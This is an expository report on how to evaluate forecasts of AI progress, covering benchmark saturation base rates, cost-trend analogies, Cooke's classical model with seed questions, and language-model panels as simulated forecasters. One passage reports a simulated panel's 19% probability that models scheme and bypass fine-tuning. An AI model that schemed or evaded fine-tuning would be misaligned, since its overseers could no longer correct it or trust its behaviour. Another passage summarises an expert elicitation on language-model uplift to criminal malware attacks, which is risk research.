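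The 42.9% supports the view of Sarma and colleagues that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, because any benchmark saturated before it is two years old must have done so. But a saturated benchmark isn't necessarily solved. If the best model scores 90% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 86%, the index is 0.86. If they score 45% and 41% on another test of the same length, the index is 0.94, so the second test counts as more saturated even though both models fail more than half of it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that leading models can cluster at low scores. To evaluate the expert's forecast, an analyst would need to know when scores on each benchmark passed 80%, and the index doesn't show that.

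The small, statistically insignificant difference between young and old benchmarks is also hard to interpret. Benchmarks that last two years may tend to last much longer, or new benchmarks may saturate faster than old ones did at the same age. Selection could also have reduced the difference. Akhtar and colleagues took some benchmarks from developers' reports, all from 2022 or later, and each of these had to appear in at least five reports. The sample would therefore miss any older benchmarks that developers had stopped reporting because they were saturated.

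### Fame and initial difficulty

Selecting benchmarks by fame can also push the frequency up. Suppose 100 benchmarks appear in one year, and the best score passes some threshold within three years on 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 become famous, but only 10 of the other 60 do, then an analyst who remembers only famous benchmarks will find that 20 out of 30 passed and estimate the rate at 67% instead of 40%.

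Restricting the class to famous benchmarks is sometimes reasonable, though, because survey organisers mostly ask about benchmarks that are already well known, and these attract more effort than obscure ones. The fair comparison is with benchmarks that were equally well known at the same stage, before anyone knew how their scores would develop. Ott and colleagues found features that could help to identify them by comparing 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, all with first results in 2018. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own public leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the others. The samples are small, so these features are rough guides, but an analyst can usually check both soon after a benchmark's release.

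Designers want a new benchmark to be hard, so they often choose questions that current models get wrong. This makes the first gains on the benchmark poor evidence about later ones. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, and the designers keep the 500 or so that it misses. It scores 0% on the finished benchmark. An equally good model whose mistakes are independent of the first one's would score about 50%, although AI has not improved. Real models share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. An analyst can reduce the problem by measuring progress on each older benchmark from the date it reached the new benchmark's present score, not from its release.

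An analyst could also match benchmarks by design. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation on larger tests and, among benchmarks of similar age, on those curated by experts. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and those with private test data, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. For FrontierMath, which has mostly private problems written by experts, the analyst would find at most four precedents in this sample, before matching on subject or starting score.

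### What ten cases can show

Suppose that after all this matching, the analyst has ten earlier benchmarks, and eight of them passed the threshold within three years. If she considered every underlying rate from 0% to 100% equally likely beforehand, then after seeing k passes in n cases her beliefs about the rate p follow a beta distribution:

p ~ Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), with mean (k + 1) / (n + 2)

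With a uniform prior, eight passes in ten cases give a Beta(9, 3) distribution for the underlying pass rate. Its mean is 75%, which is also the estimated probability that the next benchmark of this kind will pass, and its 95% interval runs from 48% to 94%. The record is therefore compatible with the expert's forecast of 60%, but also with forecasts of 50% or 90%.

Suppose the analyst finds that two of the passes may have relied on the best of several attempts, which the new question's rules don't allow. She could count them as failures, or leave them out if she can't tell what those systems would have scored in one attempt. Or she may find that nobody tested recent models on the two benchmarks already counted as failures, and leave those out.

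| Treatment of the two cases | Passes | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 of 10 | 75% | 48% to 94% |
| Two passes become failures | 6 of 10 | 58% | 31% to 83% |
| Two passes left out | 6 of 8 | 70% | 40% to 93% |
| Two failures left out | 8 of 8 | 90% | 66% to 99.7% |

All four treatments are defensible, but they lead to different conclusions. The expert's 60% is within the first three intervals and below the fourth. A colleague who said 40% would look too pessimistic on the original count but reasonable if the two passes were counted as failures. An analyst who already has an opinion about the expert could easily find a reason to prefer one row, so she should write down her rules for including and classifying cases before she looks at the outcomes.

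A larger reference class narrows the interval only slowly. With 32 passes in 40 cases, it would still run from about 65% to 89%. All of these intervals assume independent outcomes, and they would be wider if a single advance had pushed several of the benchmarks over the threshold.

### Predictions of human-level AI

Past predictions of AI milestones are another class. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date, using the midpoint of any range and the year given a 50% chance. If a prediction covered only a partial or a superintelligent AI, he used its date without adjusting it.

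The best-known result was that experts' predictions seemed no different from anyone else's. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI showed a similar pattern.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded how each prediction was made, and "expert authority" was one of the possible methods. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Some people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that there was an error, and Armstrong recalculated the results by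 the predictors' backgrounds:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong described the data as incredibly sparse. The tendency to predict human-level AI in a couple of decades remains, except among the "others", which suggests that many people chose a comfortably distant date instead of calculating one. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the idea that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

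The database is nearly useless as a reference class for new forecasts. All 15 predictions that had come due were wrong for the same reason, which is that human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so they are not independent failures. They were also bound to be wrong, because a prediction could come due only if its date passed before the event. The 15 failures therefore don't support using the formula above to give the next prediction a 1 in 17 chance of being right. Armstrong also recorded dates without probabilities, so nobody can check whether the predictors were calibrated.

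The 32 tasks in AI Impacts' 2016 survey are a better reference class because each had its own outcome. Levermore counted ten that AI had accomplished, but that share depends on which tasks AI Impacts chose. Because robotics progressed slowly, a list with more household chores would probably have produced a lower share.

### Cost trends in other technologies

Other technologies have much longer records than AI benchmarks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer. They assumed that each technology's cost changes by a constant average percentage every year, plus a random shock that carries over into later years. They backtested this model by estimating each trend from the previous five yearly changes and making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

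In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error of a forecast grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from errors in the estimated trend. With five past changes, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead and 30 for ten years ahead, so the typical error becomes five times as large.

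Because this pattern doesn't depend on the technology, Farmer and Lafond could divide each error by the technology's own volatility and test all the errors together. Most individual series were too short to show whether a forecast range had the right width, but the combined errors were enough. The simplest version of the model gave ranges that were too narrow, with squared errors about twice as large as predicted. The ranges fitted well after Farmer and Lafond allowed for shocks that tend to continue into the next year, although they chose the strength of this effect to match the same errors.

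This approach could be helpful for AI because it takes only the pattern of errors from other technologies and the rate of progress from AI's own record. It would suit time horizons better than percentage scores, which soon reach their limit. But time horizons grow much faster than costs fell for any technology in the sample. If time horizons double every 131 days, they increase almost sevenfold each year, while DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fastest, became about 2.3 times cheaper a year.

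That matters because technologies that improved faster also had larger surprises. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this relationship. At the growth rate of time horizons, one curve gives a typical yearly surprise of about 1.2 doublings and the other about 2.1. Both curves fit the technologies in the sample reasonably well, but their results differ widely for AI, which is far outside the sample. Even the smaller figure would put the ends of a 95% range at least 2.3 doublings from the central forecast after one year. METR's uncertainty about the current horizon and growth rate alone put them only 1.1 to 1.4 doublings from the central forecast for the end of 2026. Ranges based on the measurements alone may therefore be much too narrow.

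The technologies are not a random sample either. Farmer and Lafond chose them mainly because data were available, and 39 of the 53 they analysed were chemicals or metals. They left out another 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not fallen significantly. A forecaster could not have known in advance which technologies to leave out.

### Experts and models on energy costs

Few studies have scored both expert distributions and historical trends against real outcomes, but energy researchers have done so. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) tests both kinds of forecast for six technologies against their actual costs in 2019. The model forecasts used either Moore's law, in which costs fall steadily with time, or Wright's law, in which they fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

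The models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges did. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, these ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, and the models' medians were closer for five of the six technologies. The comparison of medians is weak evidence, because if experts and models had been equally good, one side would have been closer for at least five of the six about 22% of the time. The difference in the ranges is more convincing because it fits a wider pattern. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with too many outcomes outside their ranges.

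Both methods underestimated progress in almost every case. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. The errors for the six technologies may therefore not be independent, and the researchers warn against applying the results too widely.

Using several models might not have revealed the problem. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast best. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law was only slightly better than Moore's law, and that when one predicted too much progress, the other usually did too. Two trend rules may likewise agree about an AI benchmark and both be wrong for the same reason.

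According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) later asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much customisation it needs, instead of asking for its future cost. They then used the records of technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. The test covered only three technologies, and wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones. Still, AI experts could similarly judge which older benchmarks a new one resembles, and the frequency of the forecast outcome could then be calculated from those benchmarks' records.

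### Whether AI progress has usable precedents

None of these classes will help much if AI progress works differently now than it did in the past. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) describes three inputs to progress: faster hardware, better algorithms, and the number and quality of researchers. These inputs don't grow at constant rates, and they affect one another. Faster hardware, for example, lets researchers run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner. Three years of progress in the 2010s may therefore be a poor guide to three years of progress now.

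However, the older records also include periods in which methods, budgets and hardware changed, so a forecast range based on past errors reflects those changes. Farmer and Lafond make this point about their own data, which contain several clear breaks in trend. But such a range fails when changes become larger or more frequent than before, as the energy forecasts show.

A rule based on the past can become unreliable when a new input arrives. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, to illustrate how hard it is to predict a new insight. They suggested that its age was some evidence that a solution was not close. If a problem has been open for T years, a common rule puts the chance of a solution in the next s years at s / (T + s). In 2012, this gave the Riemann hypothesis about a 6% chance of being proved within ten years. But the rule becomes unreliable once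 AI can help with mathematics, because the 153 years without a proof reflected only what people could do without that help.

A more serious objection is that AI now contributes to its own development. In 2015, Brundage assumed that people would be responsible for AI progress for the foreseeable future, and he proposed measuring their effort in quality-adjusted research years. METR now attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's help with research. Sarma and colleagues consider this kind of acceleration the most relevant early sign of sudden jumps in ability.

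An analyst can adjust for a known acceleration by rescaling time. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic's models, three years now equal 5.7 years at the earlier pace, so she can count how many old benchmarks passed the threshold within 5.7 years. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives 4.5 to 8.4 years. This range would hardly matter if nine of her ten benchmarks had passed within 4.5 years. But if only two had passed by then and seven within 8.4 years, the base rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, and the pace of progress would be the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast. The adjustment also assumes that the new pace will hold. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, no earlier period shows how scores behave under such conditions, and a longer list of old benchmarks would not help.

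There are also few separate episodes. Ott and colleagues saw a slight cluster of large improvements on language tasks around 2018 and 2019, possibly because language models had become more capable in general. Benchmarks became common in their data only from about 2013. The period from then to 2026 contains about 13 non-overlapping one-year windows but only four three-year windows, however many benchmarks there were in each.

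Still, questions about benchmark scores have far more precedents than questions about general intelligence. Analysts can examine hundreds of score histories, while general intelligence has not yet arrived even once. Brundage cites a review which found that short-term technology forecasts are generally more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative forecasts more accurate than qualitative ones. The record for AI benchmarks is consistent with this, since one-year trend projections for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench were accurate enough to be useful.

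A narrow question can still have few precedents. The LEAP question about the Millennium Prize Problems had precise rules, but mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems when the panelists answered. The number of precedents depends on how many separate outcomes have occurred under roughly similar conditions. One-year questions about benchmark scores have a fair number, three-year questions have far fewer, and questions about general intelligence have none.

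A record of eight passes in ten cases is a weak test of the expert's 60% forecast for the new benchmark, because eight or more passes would happen 17% of the time even if the true rate were exactly 60%. The same record would be practically impossible if the true rate were 5%, so it could rule out an extremely pessimistic forecast. That conclusion would be much less secure if all eight benchmarks had passed in the same three years.

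## When no outcome is available yet

If analysts cannot tell from past benchmarks whether an expert's three-year forecast is reasonable, they can test the expert by asking her other questions that already have answers or soon will. They then use the results to decide how far to trust her forecast.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. Analysts have since applied it to nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat. Besides the questions of interest, experts answer seed questions, whose true values the analyst knows or will learn shortly. For each question they usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is calibrated, the intervals should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

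The calibration score measures how far the actual shares depart from those figures:

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share expected from a calibrated expert. T is zero for a perfect match and grows with the mismatch. The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as T, which is roughly the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly. The method resembles a coarse PIT test, with the p-value used as the expert's score.

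An expert could get a good mark by stating very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score:

information score = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), averaged over the questions

Here rₖ is the share of the question's range that interval k covers. A higher score means a more concentrated forecast. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores, and is zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst then averages the experts' distributions using these weights.

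Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about benchmark scores between 0% and 100%. A cautious expert's percentiles are always as far apart as 30%, 50% and 70%, and a confident expert's are always as far apart as 40%, 50% and 60%. (The information scores below use exactly these percentiles.) Three of the ten outcomes land above the confident expert's 95th percentile, so for her

T = 20 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] = 8.56

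| Expert | Outcomes in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 92% |
| Confident | 0, 2, 5, 3 | 0.036 | 1.15 | 8% |

The confident expert is twice as informative as the cautious one, but she gets little weight because her calibration score is very low. If the cautious expert gives a 30% chance that a score will pass 85% by 2031 and the confident one gives 5%, the weighted forecast is 28%, compared with 17.5% for a simple average.

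A single question can change these weights sharply. If one of the three outcomes the confident expert missed had fallen just inside her range, her calibration score would be 0.12 and, with a cut-off of 0.05, her weight would rise from zero to 24%. This could easily happen, since Epoch AI revised the OSWorld result by 6.3 points.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, note that the highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83. They describe an expert whose score falls from 0.83 to 0.39 because four of her medians are exactly right, which moves those outcomes into a different interval. They therefore advise against reading much into the difference between two scores when both are above about 0.05. This advice is sensible, but the weights are still proportional to the scores, so the expert with 0.39 would get less than half the weight she deserves.

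### Evidence for the weights

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, rescored 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75.1% had calibration scores below 0.05. Some of them may have been unlucky, because seed questions often share a cause. In three studies of political violence, conflict and oil markets, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. But even if every study's questions counted as only half as many independent ones, 52.5% of the experts would still score below 0.05.

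Whether weighting by these scores improves forecasts has to be tested separately. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies, but this test favors performance weights because it uses the same seed questions that set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes earlier comparisons of this type for reusing the same questions and for judging the winner by the same product of scores that determined the weights.

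Cross-validation avoids testing weights on the same questions used to set them. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) set the weights on about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. With ten questions, they would train on eight and test on two, repeating the process for all 45 possible pairs. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies. Their advantage came from more concentrated forecasts, since their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the loss of calibration was small. The winner still depended on the product of the calibration and concentration scores, which is not a proper scoring rule.

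Cooke and colleagues also compared how close the medians came to the truth, which avoids that problem, although they appear to have set the weights using the same questions. The average of the experts' medians had a typical error 1.46 times as large as the median of their combined distribution when the experts were weighted equally, and 1.65 times as large when they were weighted by performance. Combining full distributions therefore cut the error by about a third, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%. An organiser who can make only one improvement should collect full distributions before adding weights.

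Simulations by Calleo give some support for weighting experts under a proper score. On new questions, performance weights without a cut-off had quantile scores 13% to 19% better than equal weights. When the cut-off was chosen to make the combined forecast score best on the seed questions, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts and most of the advantage disappeared. However, the simulations assumed that each expert had the same strengths and weaknesses on the seed questions as on the new ones, which may not be true of real experts.

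### Seed questions for AI benchmarks

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that are predictions about the same subject as the questions of interest. In their example, a survey in November 2019 asks about vaccination rates that the World Health Organization would publish that December. For AI, a seed question could ask for a score that an evaluator has measured but not yet published, or for the best score on a benchmark three months from now. Past scores are a weaker choice because AI researchers may remember them, and the question would then test memory. If an organiser has to use past scores, little-known benchmarks are safer than famous ones.

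The seed questions should also have the same format as the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at stating percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. A good record on yes-or-no questions about AI may therefore be weak evidence that someone's ranges for benchmark scores are reliable.

Early guidance recommended eight to ten seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion that the Classical Method probably needs more than ten, and Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15. For benchmarks, the questions should cover different abilities and several quarters, so that the release of one new AI model can't determine most of the answers.

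LEAP's regular surveys could supply seed questions with little extra work. Its question about FrontierMath on January 1, 2026 could serve as one seed question for the panelists' 2028 and 2031 forecasts. The formulas also work for forecasts given as quartiles, with each pₖ equal to 25%.

### From months to years

The classical model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the questions of interest. This is doubtful when the seed questions cover a few months and the questions of interest cover five years. An expert may forecast next quarter's scores accurately because she knows which models are about to come out. That knowledge won't help her forecast scores in 2031, which depend more on investment, new methods and how much AI speeds up its own development.

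Sarma and colleagues propose frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. Organisers would track the calibration of machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately, and use the records to weight their longer-term forecasts. The proposal is based on the IARPA tournament of 2011–2015, which showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who forecast much better than others. But Sarma and colleagues regard how to turn such records into weights for long-term forecasts as an open problem. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy was not clearly linked to long-run views.

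The proposal would still be worthwhile because it could measure how quickly skill declines as the forecast horizon lengthens. If a group's skill relative to a simple trend were 0.4 at six months, 0.3 at a year and 0.1 at two years, there would be little reason to prefer its five-year forecasts to the trend. If its skill stayed near 0.3 at all three horizons, its longer forecasts would deserve more trust. The two-year figure would be the most useful but would take the longest to obtain. A tournament running from 2027 through 2030 would have time for eight consecutive six-month rounds but only two separate two-year rounds.

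Long-term forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target the industry planned around. A widely believed forecast of rapid AI progress could likewise attract money and researchers, or prompt governments to slow development. Such effects take time, so a record of six-month forecasts provides almost no evidence of how well forecasters allow for them.

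Another partial check is to look at how forecasters revise a long-term forecast before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster who uses her information well shouldn't expect her next revision to move her forecast up or down on average, because she would already have made that change. Her revisions should therefore average about zero over many questions. Counting upward and downward revisions is less informative, because someone who expects a sudden breakthrough may correctly lower her probability a little every month in which nothing happens, then raise it sharply once when the breakthrough comes.

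There are hints in large surveys that AI researchers revise their forecasts too slowly. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. ChatGPT came out between those surveys, so this one revision could be a reasonable response to surprising news. If the date kept moving earlier in survey after survey, that would be evidence that researchers had been reacting too slowly, even before such machines existed.

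### From scores to real-world effects

Many people care about benchmark scores mainly because of what they may imply for jobs, research or crime. A forecast of such an effect combines two kinds of judgment:

P(effect) = Σ P(effect | score) × P(score)

The sum runs over the possible scores. A record of benchmark forecasts can support only the P(score) part. AI Digest's respondents, for example, forecast several benchmarks well but underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

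The link between benchmark scores and practical effects can be weak. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Models were improving quickly on programming benchmarks at the time, so someone who had forecast the scores perfectly could still have been wrong about whether the tools saved time. Newer tools may well do so.

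Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked experts to estimate P(effect | score) directly. They studied whether a criminal group could create and deploy malware, as one step in an attack on a large company. They chose five tasks from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest and 330 for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chance of success with help from a language model, assuming that the task was the hardest one the model could solve. They also assumed that the group had full access to the model and had already tricked its way into the company's systems.

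The experts met online for two hours and spent 15 minutes on each task, first estimating alone, then discussing and revising their answers. Murray and colleagues gave them a starting point of 25% for a group without AI, which came from professional forecasters in another study. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two experts' answers because those experts had misread the question. The estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The experts disagreed widely, so these figures are best read as a trial of the method.

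Nobody could check most of these probabilities against real events. Each depends on an imagined model with a particular limit, and a real model can match at most one of the five. Even for that one, the success rate is unknown because criminals don't report their failed attempts. The 25% starting point has the same problem. People can check the benchmark forecasts, however. The best Cybench score reached 82% by the end of 2025, 20 points above AI Digest's median forecast. Anyone who had combined that forecast with the experts' estimates would have understated the risk.

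An experiment could test how much difference AI makes by giving some teams a model and asking others to do the same work without one. Detecting a rise from 25% to 35% with 80% power would take about 330 teams in each group, while detecting a rise from 25% to 65% would take only about 23. This makes the estimate for highly capable models much easier to test than the one for the models of the time. However, if the teams were made up of students or hired programmers, they might not behave as criminals would.

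The lack of validation may soon matter for regulation. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for companies to estimate risks with "state of the art" methods without defining that term. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they list validation among the field's unsolved problems.

### Language models as simulated experts

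A language model whose training data ended in 2023 may have no information about later events, so researchers can ask it to forecast hundreds of them and score the forecasts immediately. Human experts can't be tested this way because they can't forget what has happened since 2023.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, built a panel of simulated experts on this principle to produce probabilities for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The panel was 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies gave probabilities, received a summary of all the answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The process stopped early if the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points. The final forecast gave more weight to copies whose answers changed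 little between rounds.

The researchers tested the panel on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had published after December 1, 2023. The model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, who could sometimes use more than six months of later news. This is surprising, but the panel's probabilities were also less extreme, and good calibration doesn't show that the panel separated likely events from unlikely ones. Comparing Brier scores would be more convincing.

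Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely it was that various doubts about a cybersecurity safety case were justified. The panel gave probabilities of 62% to 73% for seven doubts, including that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and 19% for the possibility that models scheme and bypass fine-tuning. When the researchers repeated the process ten times, the answers varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points. The method is therefore repeatable, but repeatability is a form of agreement and isn't evidence of external validity. Unlike the Metaculus questions, these doubts had no deadline or resolution rule, so nobody can score the answers.

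The test was also far too small to support the confidence that safety cases require. Barrett and colleagues calculated that seven independent claims must each be 99.3% certain for the whole argument to be 95% certain. Showing with 95% confidence that a given kind of claim is true at least 99.3% of the time would take about 430 independent cases without a failure.

A much larger test gave worse results. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into 17,429 questions, called CUSP. It tested six models on events after each model's training data ended. GPT-5.4 picked the method behind an advance from four options 79.2% of the time. But when asked whether a stated advance would happen by a given date, it was right only 49.1% of the time. No model did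 better than 52.6% on these questions, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%.

Unlike ordinary benchmark forecasting questions, many of these yes-or-no questions described a real advance with one detail changed, so a model could foresee the general direction of research and still answer wrongly. The result is therefore weak evidence that the same models would do no better than chance at forecasting whether a benchmark score will pass 85%.

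The models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from 4 months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a bias, but the choice of events would produce some of this lateness even without one. Every dated advance had happened by March 2026, and leaving out those still to come makes even a calibrated forecaster's dates look too late. The models did worse than a rule that always gave the average date of the events, but that comparison is unfair because nobody could have known the average in advance.

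One question was directly about a benchmark. The models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, which was 79.6% in April 2026, would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that score in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is a better test because the researchers wrote the question before the outcome was known, but it is a single case.

### Leakage, and why a model's record is its own

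All such tests depend on preventing leakage, which happens when information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. A model's training data may include pages from after its official end date, a search tool may return an old page that someone has since updated, or a question may contain a name that a method received only after it succeeded. Wu and colleagues removed such names. They also dated each advance by its earliest appearance across several databases, because a paper often circulates months before a journal publishes it.

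Their web search experiment indicates how much leakage can matter. They scored predicted dates from 0 to 1, with 1 for the exact month. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.07 when it could search only pages from before its training data ended, and by another 0.44 when it could search everything. Even a small leak could therefore hide a model's real forecasting ability.

People can also have prior knowledge of the outcomes they are asked to predict. Wu and colleagues gave human participants and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, and the participants answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. But many of the advances had already happened. The researchers told participants to skip any they recognised, and some participants may have half-remembered others, so the real gap could be smaller.

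If the gap is even partly real, a model's results can't substitute for human experts' results. The two make different mistakes from the same evidence, so the quality of GPT-4o's forecasts doesn't show whether a mathematician's probabilities for FrontierMath are calibrated. Telling a model to answer as an economist doesn't give it an economist's unpublished knowledge or blind spots. Fifty copies of one model share the same training, so their errors are likely to be highly correlated, and their record is closer to one forecaster's than to fifty forecasters'.

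A model's record would be more relevant if its probabilities had closely matched those of particular experts on many earlier questions. Researchers could then use that record to estimate how well those experts would have forecast other past events. But they would first need many of the experts' own forecasts to establish the match.
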